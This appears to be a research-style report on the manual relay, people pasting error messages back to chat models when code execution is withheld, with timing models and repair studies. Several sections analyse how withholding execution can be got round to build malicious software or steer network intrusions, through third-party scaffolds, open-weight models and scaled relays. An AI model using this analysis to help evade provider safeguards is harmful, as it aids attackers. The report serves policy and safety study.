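# Pasting Error Messages Back to a Chat Model When Code Execution Is Withheld

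## Withheld code execution and the manual relay

Large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code but cannot run it on their own. The code has to run on a computer, which can belong to the company that offers the model or to the user. A company can therefore offer a model that writes code without running any of it. The user can still copy the program from the chat, run it on their own computer, and paste the output back so that the model can correct its work.

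This procedure is a manual relay, a loop in which a person runs the model's code or commands and pastes the results back into the chat. In an agent loop, software runs them and returns the results. Either way, the model receives execution feedback, which is any output from running code, such as error messages, printed text and test results.

A company may decline to run code to save money or to protect its own machines. It may also hope to make misuse harder, since malicious software, like other software, often needs several tries before it works. Withholding execution does less to prevent misuse if the manual relay is a good substitute.

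### Why first drafts fail

A model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes this process as completion, in which the model is given the opening of a sentence, or of a Python function that downloads a file, and supplies a likely continuation. In a chat, software lays out the conversation as a script for the model to continue. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. The manual relay needs no special facility because an error message pasted into the chat becomes part of that script, along with the code that caused the error.

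Nothing in this process checks the code. Small mistakes can break a program, and a program also depends on facts about the user's computer, such as file names or installed software versions. The model lacks these facts unless someone puts them into the conversation.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems. Each program either failed to compile (the step that translates code into a form a machine can run) or crashed when run. The most common compilation errors were elementary. The code used a library without the line that loads it, mixed incompatible data types, or referred to a variable it had never declared. Missing library lines made up 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++, and mismatched types made up about 43% in Java and in Rust.

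Most of the models in the study were small or old, and better models make far fewer of these errors. On the same C++ problems, the small model Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compilation errors, while the larger and more recent gpt-oss-120b made 102, only one of which was a missing library line. Better models can still fail when the code depends on details of the user's computer that they haven't been given, such as the name of a file. Contest problems hardly test for this, because they specify their input in advance.

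When a Python program crashes, it prints an error report called a traceback. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, the last line gives the type of error and some detail, and the lines above it show where in the code the error occurred. This narrows the search from the whole program to one place and one kind of fault. In Microsoft's beginner lesson *Use tracebacks to find errors*, the user tries to open a picture that does not exist, and the traceback ends with the error's type, FileNotFoundError, and the picture's full path.

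Error messages have limits. According to the Python documentation, the place where Python detects a syntax error is not always the place that needs fixing. A program that runs to the end and prints a wrong answer produces no traceback. Nogueira and colleagues left wrong answers out of their study because recognising one requires somebody to work out what the program was supposed to do. In a manual relay, the user usually has to do this.

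### A worked example

Suppose someone keeps household expenses in a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) and asks a chat model for a Python script that adds up the year's spending. The manual relay might go like this.

1. The model replies with a short script that opens a file called expenses.csv and sums the column of amounts. The person copies the script, saves it and runs it. Python stops with a FileNotFoundError, and the person pastes the traceback into the chat.
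2. The traceback establishes that no file called expenses.csv is there, but it does not contain the file's real name. The model replies with a command that lists the contents of the folder. The person runs the command and pastes the list, in which the file appears as expenses_2026.csv.
3. The model replies with the script again, now with the right name. Python opens the file and stops at the addition with a TypeError, because the script has read the amounts as text and Python cannot add text to a number. The person pastes the new traceback.
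4. The model replies with a version that first converts each amount to a number. The script prints a total. The person pastes that too, and the model closes with a sentence about the year's spending.

A turn is one model reply followed by one result returned to the model, so the job took four turns. Each turn included some handoff time, which is the time the person spent copying, running and pasting, not counting the time the model took to reply and the program took to run.

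In the agent loop, the person types the same request once, into a program on the same computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the request and a description of the tools it can use, such as one that runs commands. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

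With the expenses, the loop can go through the same four turns: the missing file, the folder listing, the type error and the total. It might well list the folder first and save a turn. The person handles none of the errors and sees the result at the end. Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, to mean everything from the user's request to the final answer, and notes that one such turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

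A scaffold is the program around the model that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. Bolin calls it a harness, and Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a coding harness as the software scaffold around a model.

If the person copies the full output accurately, the model receives much the same text in both loops, including the traceback. But the manual relay takes the person's time and attention at every turn, and they can make mistakes in copying.

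### From chat windows to coding agents

ChatGPT had no tools when it launched in November 2022, and people used it in a manual relay from the start. The first sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2022) begins with a user pasting in code that does not work as expected. ChatGPT's replies contain a suggested fix, followed by a request for more details about what happens when the user runs the code.

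Hosted execution, in which code runs on the AI company's own machines, followed in 2023. The code usually runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. OpenAI tested a tool called Code Interpreter in March and released it to ChatGPT subscribers in July. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes the company's description of a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment". The Decoder reported that the code could not reach the internet and that each session had a limit on resources.

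Coding agents became products in 2025, when Anthropic announced its first, Claude Code, in February and OpenAI released its Codex command-line tool in April. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a program that reads and edits a user's files, writes and runs tests, and uses command-line tools. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, says that the ability to run code defines such agents and that a model's output has limited value without it. That judgement fits a model whose code nobody runs better than one whose code a person is willing to run.

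About three weeks before Claude Code came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming while hardly looking at the code. "When I get error messages I just copy paste them in with no comment," Karpathy wrote in the post, reproduced in Willison (2025), adding that this usually fixed the problem. When it did not, Karpathy worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. Karpathy was using Composer, a tool in the code editor Cursor that was already more than a chat window, but still pasted the error messages back by hand. Karpathy is an expert programmer and recommended the method only for throwaway weekend projects. Still, the person in the relay the post describes contributes no diagnosis, so someone unable to diagnose the error would have pasted the same text.

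Usage data suggest that pasting errors back was common. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025 and sorted them by how people worked with the model. In "feedback loop" conversations, Claude does the task and the user helps by checking the result, for instance by sending errors back. These made up 21.3% of coding conversations on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product, and 35.8% on Claude Code, which could have run the code itself. The category includes more than pasted error messages, so 21.3% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of Claude.ai coding conversations that consisted mainly of a manual relay.

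Coding work has since been moving towards agents. Anthropic (2026) found that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in API traffic, much of it from Claude Code. These tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026.

### What a company can withhold

"Withholding execution" can refer to several different decisions, and they leave the user in quite different positions.

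When a company withholds hosted execution, the user loses a convenient and safe place to run code but can still run it on their own machine. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that tools differ mainly in where the code runs, which is either on Anthropic's infrastructure or in the user's own application. If a company drops only the tools that run on its own machines, the user still has a complete agent loop and does not need to relay results manually. Losing a sandbox without internet access makes little difference to an attacker, because code inside it cannot reach anyone else's computer. The company, however, no longer observes the code running and sees only what comes back into the conversation.

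It can withhold the tool-calling interface, the agreed format in which a model writes its requests to run a command. Anthropic trains its models on the exact formats it publishes for common operations such as running commands and editing files, and reports that the models call these tools more reliably, and recover from errors better, than they do with home-made equivalents. But a model can also write a command as ordinary text, and a scaffold can extract it from the reply. Goedecke built an agent this way on GPT-3, before tool calls existed. More recently, a team at Princeton and Stanford built mini-swe-agent, an open-source scaffold that works with any model and without the tool-calling interface. *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, puts its core at about 100 lines of code. The scaffold scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up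 of real software problems, so a capable model can do that kind of work without the special format.

If a company withholds a finished agent product, such as Claude Code or Codex, a user can use a scaffold that someone else has published. Codex's command-line program is open source, and Bolin points out that users can direct it to any service that accepts the same form of request. A user can also write a scaffold. Willison estimates that a simple loop on top of an existing model takes a few dozen lines of code, but warns that a good one takes much more work.

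Finally, a company can withhold API access and offer the model only through a chat window. All the workarounds above assume that the user's software can send text to the model and receive its replies. Without that connection, a scaffold can't work, and the user is back to copying and pasting. Software can still operate the chat page in the user's place, although this is clumsier than a direct connection. Another company may sell API access to a comparable model. The user can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware, where no company can withhold access, though the best of these models are some months behind the leading ones.

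The manual relay becomes necessary when the chat window is the only way to reach a model that the user cannot replace. A company that withholds only hosted execution does not make the relay necessary.

That case raises two questions. The first is how much slower the work goes, and how much worse the finished code is, when a person carries every result. The second is whether withholding execution prevents harm or only delays it. The size of the slowdown doesn't settle the second question, because a relay that takes ten times as long may still let one patient person finish a malicious program, while a much smaller slowdown could defeat an operation that has to try thousands of targets before the defenders notice.

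## What a person in the loop costs in time, scale and accuracy

How much slower the relay is depends on four quantities. Let N be the number of turns a job needs, m the time the model takes to reply, x the time the code takes to run, and h the handoff time. If both loops need the same number of turns, the agent loop takes N(m + x) and the manual relay takes N(m + x + h). Dividing the second by the first gives:

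relay time / agent time = 1 + h/(m + x)

The ratio doesn't depend on N, so a long job slows down by the same factor as a short one. But the added time, N × h, grows with every turn.

Assuming a handoff takes 45 seconds, a turn in which the model replies in four seconds and the code runs in one goes from 5 seconds to 50, which is ten times as long. If the model thinks for five minutes before it replies, the turn goes from about 300 seconds to 345, which is only 15% longer.

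Real coding work contains both kinds of turn. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. At the median, the model took 4.9 seconds per step and the tools 0.1 seconds, so a 45-second handoff would make a typical turn about ten times as long. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 seconds for the model and 16.8 seconds for the tools. A few long commands raised the tool average, as calls of more than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but took 85% of the tool time. The length of a whole job depends on the averages, so the same handoff at every step would make a job about 2.6 times as long.

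The handoff adds proportionally even less time when the model reasons at length. In the relayed penetration tests in *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), the model reasoned for 99.3 seconds per cycle on one target, so a 45-second handoff would add at most about 45% to each cycle.

### From turns to hours

A small ratio can still mean many hours of work. The table shows how much time handoffs add to three jobs at the assumed 45 seconds, and with a faster and a slower person.

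| Job | Turns | 15 s per handoff | 45 s per handoff | 100 s per handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coding task | 40 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 67 minutes |
| One very long project | 3,000 | 12.5 hours | 37.5 hours | 83 hours |
| 40 turns on each of 1,000 targets | 40,000 | 167 hours | 500 hours | 1,111 hours |

Forty turns is a realistic figure for a moderately hard task. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Nemotron-3 30B took a median of 39 to 42 turns on problems from SWE-bench, and the larger Nemotron-3 550B took 70 to 74. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts from the user, each leading to around ten actions by the model. Without the agent, a user who now writes four messages might also have to paste about forty results into the chat.

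Many requests are much smaller. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request needed two tool calls and the average request 10.8, while one request in a hundred needed 113 or more. Relaying by hand takes a minute or two for the median request.

Three thousand turns is far outside ordinary use, but agents do run that long. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, in April 2026, it described two long runs. In one, the model made over 4,000 tool calls in about 12 hours while speeding up another model on a Mac. In the other, it made over 1,000 calls in 13 hours while rewriting parts of a financial trading engine. If a person had pasted each result back separately, taking 45 seconds each time, the first run would have taken about 50 hours more, making it about five times as long. The second would have taken 12.5 hours more, roughly doubling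 its length.

### How long a handoff takes

Direct timings of the handoff are hard to find, and the nearest substitutes all include other work. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), six experienced terminal users each worked through 84 small tasks in one to four hours, or roughly 43 to 171 seconds per task. That time includes reading the screen and deciding what to type, which a person relaying messages can mostly leave to the model, but that person also has to move text between two windows.

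Typical intervals between chat messages are longer than 45 seconds. *Raincheck* (2026) found a median of 101.4 seconds between the start of the model's reply and the user's next message in a sample of 102 chatbot conversations that included images or other media. That figure can include time the model spent writing. Zhu and colleagues found a median wait of 1.4 minutes for the next human message. People in both samples were reading, thinking and composing new requests, and some had left the desk, so 45 seconds looks reasonable for someone who is paying attention and only has to copy, run and paste. A practised user with short outputs could well be faster.

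Calendar time can far exceed labour time, because people stop between replies. *ShareChat* (2025) reports mean user response times of 931 seconds on Grok and 1,580 on ChatGPT, after removing the most extreme cases, while the models took 18 to 25 seconds on average. Forty returns at 931 seconds each would take more than ten hours, although the labour might be half an hour. An agent loop keeps working through lunch and overnight. If handoffs stretched the longer of the two Kimi runs to about 62 hours, it would fill nearly eight eight-hour working days.

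### The limit on one person's throughput

While waiting for the model or the code, the person in a relay can serve a second chat. This uses the waiting time but doesn't shorten the handoffs. If each handoff takes 45 seconds of a person's attention, that person can return at most 80 results an hour (3,600 divided by the handoff time in seconds), however many chats are open. With one chat, at the average model and tool times in *TraceLab*, the person can return about 49 an hour.

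Few people would stay at the limit of 80 for long. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and individual peaks ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who described a cloud service that took 20 small, separate jobs. The developers overlooked agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. A dashboard built for supervising agents raised the peak number per person by about one on average. These agents ran their own commands, so someone relaying results by hand would have more to do in each session and could also paste an error into the wrong chat.

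Software has no comparable limit per operator. Moonshot says that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents at once. If each worked at the average pace in *TraceLab*, about 127 results an hour, together they would return about 38,000 results an hour, as many as 480 people could paste without a break. Reaching that rate requires money for computing and an account that allows that many requests, but no more operators.

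An organisation can also get past the human limit by hiring more people. The 500 hours for 1,000 targets are about twelve and a half working weeks for one person, or one week for thirteen. The work needs little skill if the person only copies. A company would just pay wages, but a criminal group would also run a greater risk of exposure with each person it recruits.

Operators are also strongly tempted to automate the handoff. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes how its author, a mathematician, at first checked on a coding agent now and then and typed the next prompt by hand. This was manageable because the $20 subscriptions quickly ran out of credit, and most of the time was spent waiting for the weekly limit to reset. A $200 subscription required faster prompting, so the mathematician wrote a short script that sent the prompt whenever the screen had not changed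 for 60 seconds. The agent ran in a terminal, which is easier to automate than a chat page. Even so, the episode shows that handoff time matters little while a usage limit holds the work back, and that operators have a reason to write a script once they notice the delay.

### Doing more in each turn

The added time is N × h, so it falls in proportion to the number of turns. The model can bundle several commands into one script, so the person runs it once and pastes one block of output. In the expenses example, the first reply could have been a script that listed the folder and printed the first lines of every table in it. The output would have included the file's name, and might have shown how the amounts were written, before the model tried to add anything up.

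*ACE* (2026) describes an agent for editing slide presentations that can send a list of operations in a single call. The agent averaged 5.6 model calls per task for 26.1 operations. If a person took 45 seconds for each handoff, the handoffs would take about four minutes per task, compared with almost 20 if every operation needed its own.

Slide edits suit batching into one script because the model can often plan many of them before seeing the result of the first. Debugging and breaking into a network suit it less well because the next command often depends on the output of the last. A script can include branches for the outcomes the model foresees, but it has to stop and wait for the model when something else happens.

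Writing a longer program in each reply also saves turns, but Python normally stops at the first unhandled error, so three such errors in a long script can take three turns to find. Compilers for other languages often report several errors at once.

Better models and scaffolds sometimes need fewer turns. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) evaluates the second version of PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model to conduct penetration tests. On one benchmark, the program needed a median of 12 model calls per task, compared with 15.6 for the baselines, and succeeded in 85% of tasks, compared with 61%. On a test network of five machines, however, it made 18% more calls than the baselines because it explored more thoroughly, and it compromised four machines while they compromised two.

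The Nemotron results support the same conclusion. The larger model took more turns than the smaller one, probably in part because the smaller one often gave up, ending 27.8% of its SWE-bench runs without an edit. When the researchers removed the scaffold's planning component, the small model's median fell from about 40 turns to 5, and the share of runs without an edit rose to 68.6%. The large model went from 74 turns to 108. A low turn count therefore helps a person relaying messages only if the task gets done. The large model's result also suggests that asking for a plan first might save a chat user some pasting, although nobody in that study used a chat window.

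### Building a tool and using it

The formula applies only while the model is in the loop. A finished program runs at the same speed whether a person or a scaffold passed error messages to the model during development, and it needs no more handoffs unless something has to change.

At scale, the delay depends heavily on whether the model has to see the results from each computer. If a program takes 40 turns to develop and then runs unchanged on 1,000 computers, the relay adds 30 minutes in total, or 1.8 seconds per computer. If each computer instead needs its own 40 turns, because the model has to look at every result before choosing the next command, the relay adds 500 hours. Intermediate cases are probably common. A program that works on 950 of the computers and needs 40 turns of repair for each of the other 50 would require about 25 hours of handoffs from the operator.

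Withholding execution therefore has the most effect on work that someone has to steer step by step, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar network, where the delay also gives the defenders more time to notice. It matters least for software that somebody writes once and uses many times, which includes much malicious software and most ordinary programs. Such software needs new versions when its environment changes or security products start detecting it, and each new version requires the handoffs again. But a few extra hours per version matter little if the program then runs for weeks.

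### What gets lost on the way

The discussion so far assumes that the person copies everything perfectly. In practice, people leave things out, and the model then works from an incomplete account of what happened.

When a program prints thousands of lines, the user may paste only the last screenful, which can leave out the first error and keep the later ones it caused. Limits on how much the model can take in can also force users to choose what to paste. In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing security flaws with a chat model, the model could not take in whole files at once, so participants had to select the snippets they thought relevant. Someone who does not understand a fault will find it hard to judge which lines matter.

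Users also describe errors instead of pasting them. "It still doesn't work" leaves out the type of error and the line number. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, studied 18 public accounts of people developing software with AI, and separated messages that state a condition the next output can meet or fail from messages that do not, such as a report that something is broken. In the four clearest contrasts, the model's next attempt took up what the user wanted when the message stated such a condition. The evidence is thin because it consists of people's own recollections, but the pattern is plausible. A full traceback would at least show the model which error has to disappear.

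Some results are not text. Lovelace and colleagues note that in the University of Virginia tests, the operator had to describe graphical screens to the model in words. A screenshot avoids this if the chat accepts images, although it can still omit anything outside the visible part of the window.

The omissions hardest to notice concern the state of the user's machine. The user may have renamed a file since the last turn, run the old version of the script by mistake, or installed something in another window. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) examined developers' conversations with ChatGPT about software issues and found that missing context was the most frequent fault in their prompts. It occurred 262 times in conversations about issues that were still open, and 77 times in the 849 prompts about closed issues. Difficult issues may stay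 open for other reasons, so these counts don't show that missing context kept them open.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang et al., 2026) found the same weakness among 41 participants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string. The researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context held back participants using an AI assistant more than the model's reasoning did. Autonomous agents working on the same puzzles beat most of the human teams in about a fifth of the cumulative running time, and the best agent would have come second. The comparison reflects much more than the effect of relaying error messages by hand, because the participants also decided what to attempt, and more than half had little or no expertise in such puzzles.

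Agent loops lose information too. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold may replace the earlier part with a summary, which happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions in *TraceLab*. A person in the loop can also add information that no program would return. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). A relay lets the user do this at every turn.

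### A simple model of handoff errors

Suppose each handoff by a person loses something vital with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all N handoffs pass intact is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, that chance is 67% for 40 handoffs, 37% for 100 and practically zero for 3,000. Even if p is 0.1%, the chance for 3,000 handoffs is only 5%.

Most of the information lost when a person relays error messages can be recovered. The files and the program are still on the user's computer, so the person can run the command again and paste the whole output. If the model has fixed the wrong thing, the original error usually comes back on the next run. The model can also ask for what it needs. Even in Claude Code, where the model can run commands itself, Anthropic found that 21% of the times the model stopped on its own were to gather diagnostic information or test results.

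If a lost detail can be recovered, the loss adds turns instead of ruining the whole job. If each repair takes three extra turns, a 100-turn job with a 1% loss rate will average about one loss, which adds a little over two minutes of handoffs at 45 seconds each. The 37% is also too low because it assumes that losses are independent. If one user in ten loses something in every tenth handoff and the other nine lose nothing, the average rate is still 1%, but at least 90% of users complete 100 turns without a loss.

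Recovery depends on the user carrying on. Anthropic's study of expertise found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, users rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of them without any code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Pasting results back to the model takes more patience, and those users did not have to do it.

Two kinds of loss remain serious even for a patient user. Some losses produce no error, as when the user leaves out a warning and the program then prints a plausible but wrong total. Others lead to an action nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or, in an intrusion, setting off an alarm. The 37% is closer to the truth for these losses, and the relay's safety depends on how rare they are.

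## How much an error message helps a model fix code

Pasting output back to the model is worth the time only if it helps the model write better code on the next try. Researchers have measured this by giving models faulty programs with different kinds of feedback and counting the successful repairs. Software sends the feedback in these experiments, but the results also apply when a person pastes the same text.

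### Pasting an error or describing it

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5) on repairing a faulty Python function for each of 572 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval (short exercises), CoderEval (functions from real projects) and SWE-bench Verified. Each model made one repair attempt with each of six kinds of feedback, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the task's tests.

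| Feedback the model received | Nearest equivalent in a manual relay | Repaired in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice and all the tool output | A specialist who pastes everything and explains it | 63.6% |
| Advice from a model that had seen the correct solution | A specialist who already knows the answer | 62.9% |
| Test results, including any traceback | Pasting the full output | 57.9% |
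| A bare statement that the code is wrong | "It doesn't work" | 53.1% |
| Warnings from pylint, which checks code without running it | Pasting the warnings from a code editor | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the solution | A competent user's guess at the cause | 48.8% |

These figures roughly indicate how much performance drops when a user describes an error instead of pasting it. The model scored 4.8 percentage points lower when told only that the code was wrong than when given the test results. With a guess at the cause, it scored 9.1 points lower, so guessing was worse than giving no diagnosis. An accurate summary that kept the type of error and the failing value would presumably lower the score less, but Dai and colleagues did not test one.

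In one of their examples, a program called a function with too many arguments. Given the traceback, which identified the mismatch, the model removed the extra argument. Given the bare statement, it made a superficial change that left the mistake in place. Given the guess at the cause, it wrote a longer and more complicated program that still contained the mistake.

The loss grows over several rounds of repair. Dai and colleagues also let the models make three repairs in a row, with new feedback after each. On average across the five models and three sets of tasks, models given test results scored 4.6 points higher than those given the bare statement after the first repair, and 7.4 points higher after the third.

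A skilled person can add something to the output, but probably less than the table suggests. Expert advice beat test results by 5 points overall and by almost 11 on the SWE-bench tasks, but the advice came from a model that could see the correct solution. A programmer relaying errors would have to find the fault first, so the 5 points are closer to an upper limit. For a user who can't diagnose the error, pasting it without comment, as Karpathy did, seems like the right policy.

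The main result has held up in Python. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment on the 394 HumanEval and CoderEval tasks. Test results beat the bare statement by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a smaller trial with 50 Java tasks and GPT-4o mini, test results had no significant advantage. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the Java test reports may have carried less information.

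### What the first few rounds contribute

Test results help partly because they show what the program should do. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran two versions of one repair tool on basic Python tasks. When the first prompt already contained the tests, the first repair raised the share of completed tasks by only 4.6%. When the prompt left them out, few first drafts passed, and the first repair increased the share almost tenfold. A chat user who gives examples of the correct output at the start can therefore avoid a round of pasting results back to the model.

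Kiecker and colleagues let Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini make up to ten repairs on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating programs between languages. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain. In a simple setup that imitated a person working in a chat, for example, the number of completed tasks rose by 267% after the first repair, 92% after the second and about 12% after each of the next two. No repair from the sixth on added more than 2%.

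At 45 seconds per handoff, four repairs to one self-contained piece of code take three minutes of a person's time. A 40-turn project consists of many such pieces and also involves finding and reading files.

### Fresh attempts as a rival to repair

Each repair gives the model another attempt, and a new attempt sometimes succeeds even without feedback because model output is partly random. A chat user can ask for several versions of a program and try each one. To measure the value of feedback, researchers therefore have to compare repairs with the same number of fresh attempts.

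If each fresh attempt succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 30%, at least one of three attempts would succeed 66% of the time. In practice the rate is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and some tasks are too hard for it.

Two studies by researchers at Meta made this comparison on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems: *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024). *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared the two methods on MBPP+, a set of 378 basic Python tasks, using small models and up to eight retries. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

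| Study | Model | Attempts | Solved with fresh attempts | Solved with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehring and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Gehring and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 27.6% | 23.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 32.9% | 35.4% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1 + 8 retries | 74.9% | 68.8% |
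| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1 + 8 retries | 82.0% | 81.0% |

For these models, repair was at best slightly better than starting again. Verma's experiment helps explain why. In one version, the model received only its failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In another, it also received the failing input, the expected result and the actual result. The extra information made no measurable difference. Including the failed program lowered the smallest model's score by 6.1 points compared with a fresh attempt.

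Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning the model stays close to its earlier answer. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that larger models also changed the program less when the feedback was more detailed. Small changes suit a minor bug but not a program built on the wrong idea. A chat user can avoid anchoring by asking again in a new conversation.

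Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is good, so it should affect stronger models less. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), up to five repairs on HumanEval matched or beat five fresh attempts for every model except one with 8 billion parameters, and used fewer tokens. The fresh attempts used a more random setting, so the feedback may not account for all of the difference.

### Training a model to use feedback

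Gehring and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to use feedback better. During training, the model had up to three attempts at each problem and saw the results of a few public tests after each failure. It earned a reward if its final program passed both those tests and a hidden set. With three attempts and feedback, Llama 3.1 70B solved 27.4% of problems before this training and 40.1% after it. With three fresh attempts and no feedback, the trained model solved 30.3%. Feedback therefore added almost ten points after training, compared with about one point before.

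The researchers then checked whether the trained model was using the content of the feedback. After a failed attempt, they ran a faulty program written for an unrelated problem and gave the model that program's results instead of the results from its own code. The model still had its extra attempts and its earlier code. It repaired far fewer errors, so it must have been using the information about its own program, not just benefiting from more attempts.

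The swap hurt performance much less when the researchers gave the model ten attempts at each problem and counted any success as a solution. Without useful results, the model apparently tried a variety of programs instead. The experiment probably overstates how much feedback helps compared with having none, since irrelevant results can also mislead a model.

*MURPHY* (2025) develops this kind of training further by giving a failed attempt credit if its error message leads to a later success. Small Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models trained this way scored up to 6 points higher than those trained on feedback with earlier methods. The weak 2024 results for models without such training are therefore poor evidence of how well a model with it can use a pasted error.

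### When the program runs but the answer is wrong

A wrong answer reveals much less about the fault than a crash with a traceback. When a test fails because the program's answer is wrong, the error message points to the line of the test, wherever the fault is. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, found that such failures accounted for 79% of the tasks still unsolved after five repairs on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and all of those still unsolved on HumanEval.

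Adnan and Kuhn express the difference in bits. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit. The program's actual answer can carry more, and an execution trace, which is a record of the variables' values as the program runs, can carry more still. Let L be the faulty line, b the verdict, y the answer and τ the trace, and let I(L; b) be the information that b carries about L. Then:

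I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

The trace contains at least as much information as the answer, and the answer at least as much as the verdict, because each determines the next. This limits how much each kind of feedback can help, but a model may still fail to use the information.

Adnan and Kuhn took the tasks that Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7B to 72B, had failed to solve with five repairs. They compared six fresh attempts with a new repair loop that added a trace, written as comments beside the lines of code. On BigCodeBench, the loop with traces solved 299 of 1,014 cases and fresh attempts solved 227. On HumanEval, the loop solved 21 of 40 and fresh attempts solved 20. On LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems, the loop solved 22 of 449 and fresh attempts solved 29, a difference small enough to be chance.

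Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a trace helps when the idea behind the program is right and a detail is wrong. In competition problems the idea itself is more often wrong, and the trace then only records the wrong method running. On BigCodeBench, the advantage of traces over fresh attempts grew with model size. With fresh attempts, the 7B model solved 26% of the remaining tasks but the 72B model solved only 16%, whereas models given traces solved 27–33% at every size.

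A user can also relay a trace of the program's important values. The model can add lines that print them, and the user runs the program once and pastes the output. On BigCodeBench, providing one trace solved 299 cases, compared with 261 when every failing test had a trace, so the paste can stay short.

### Tests that the model writes itself

The experiments so far supplied tests with correct answers. In ordinary use nobody has written any, so an agent often writes its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. On a stricter version of HumanEval, Claude solved 89.0% of problems at the first attempt. Two rounds of repair with correct tests raised this to 94.5%, but two rounds with Claude's own tests lowered it to 79.3%.

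Each model wrote ten tests per problem, and only 44–59% of these sets contained no wrong answers. On easy problems, a failed test was more likely to mean a bad test than a bad program, so the model changed code that already worked. On the competition problems in LiveCodeBench, more of the programs were wrong. GPT-4o improved there from 46.0% to 49.1% when it learned only whether its program had passed the tests it had written, but Claude fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it saw the details of each failure.

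Traces reduced the harm. When the models saw values from running the code on their own test inputs, but no verdict, most scores rose slightly or stayed about the same.

Relaying results by hand may have an advantage over letting an agent run its own tests overnight, because the user is there to correct the model. For example, someone who knows roughly what they spent last year can tell the model that a total is ten times too high.

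### Recent agents that cannot run the code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing withheld execution on recent models. The researchers gave 200 SWE-bench bugs to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to Codex with GPT-5.2. In one condition, the agents could run the project's code without limit. In another, the researchers told them not to run it and left out the libraries it needed.

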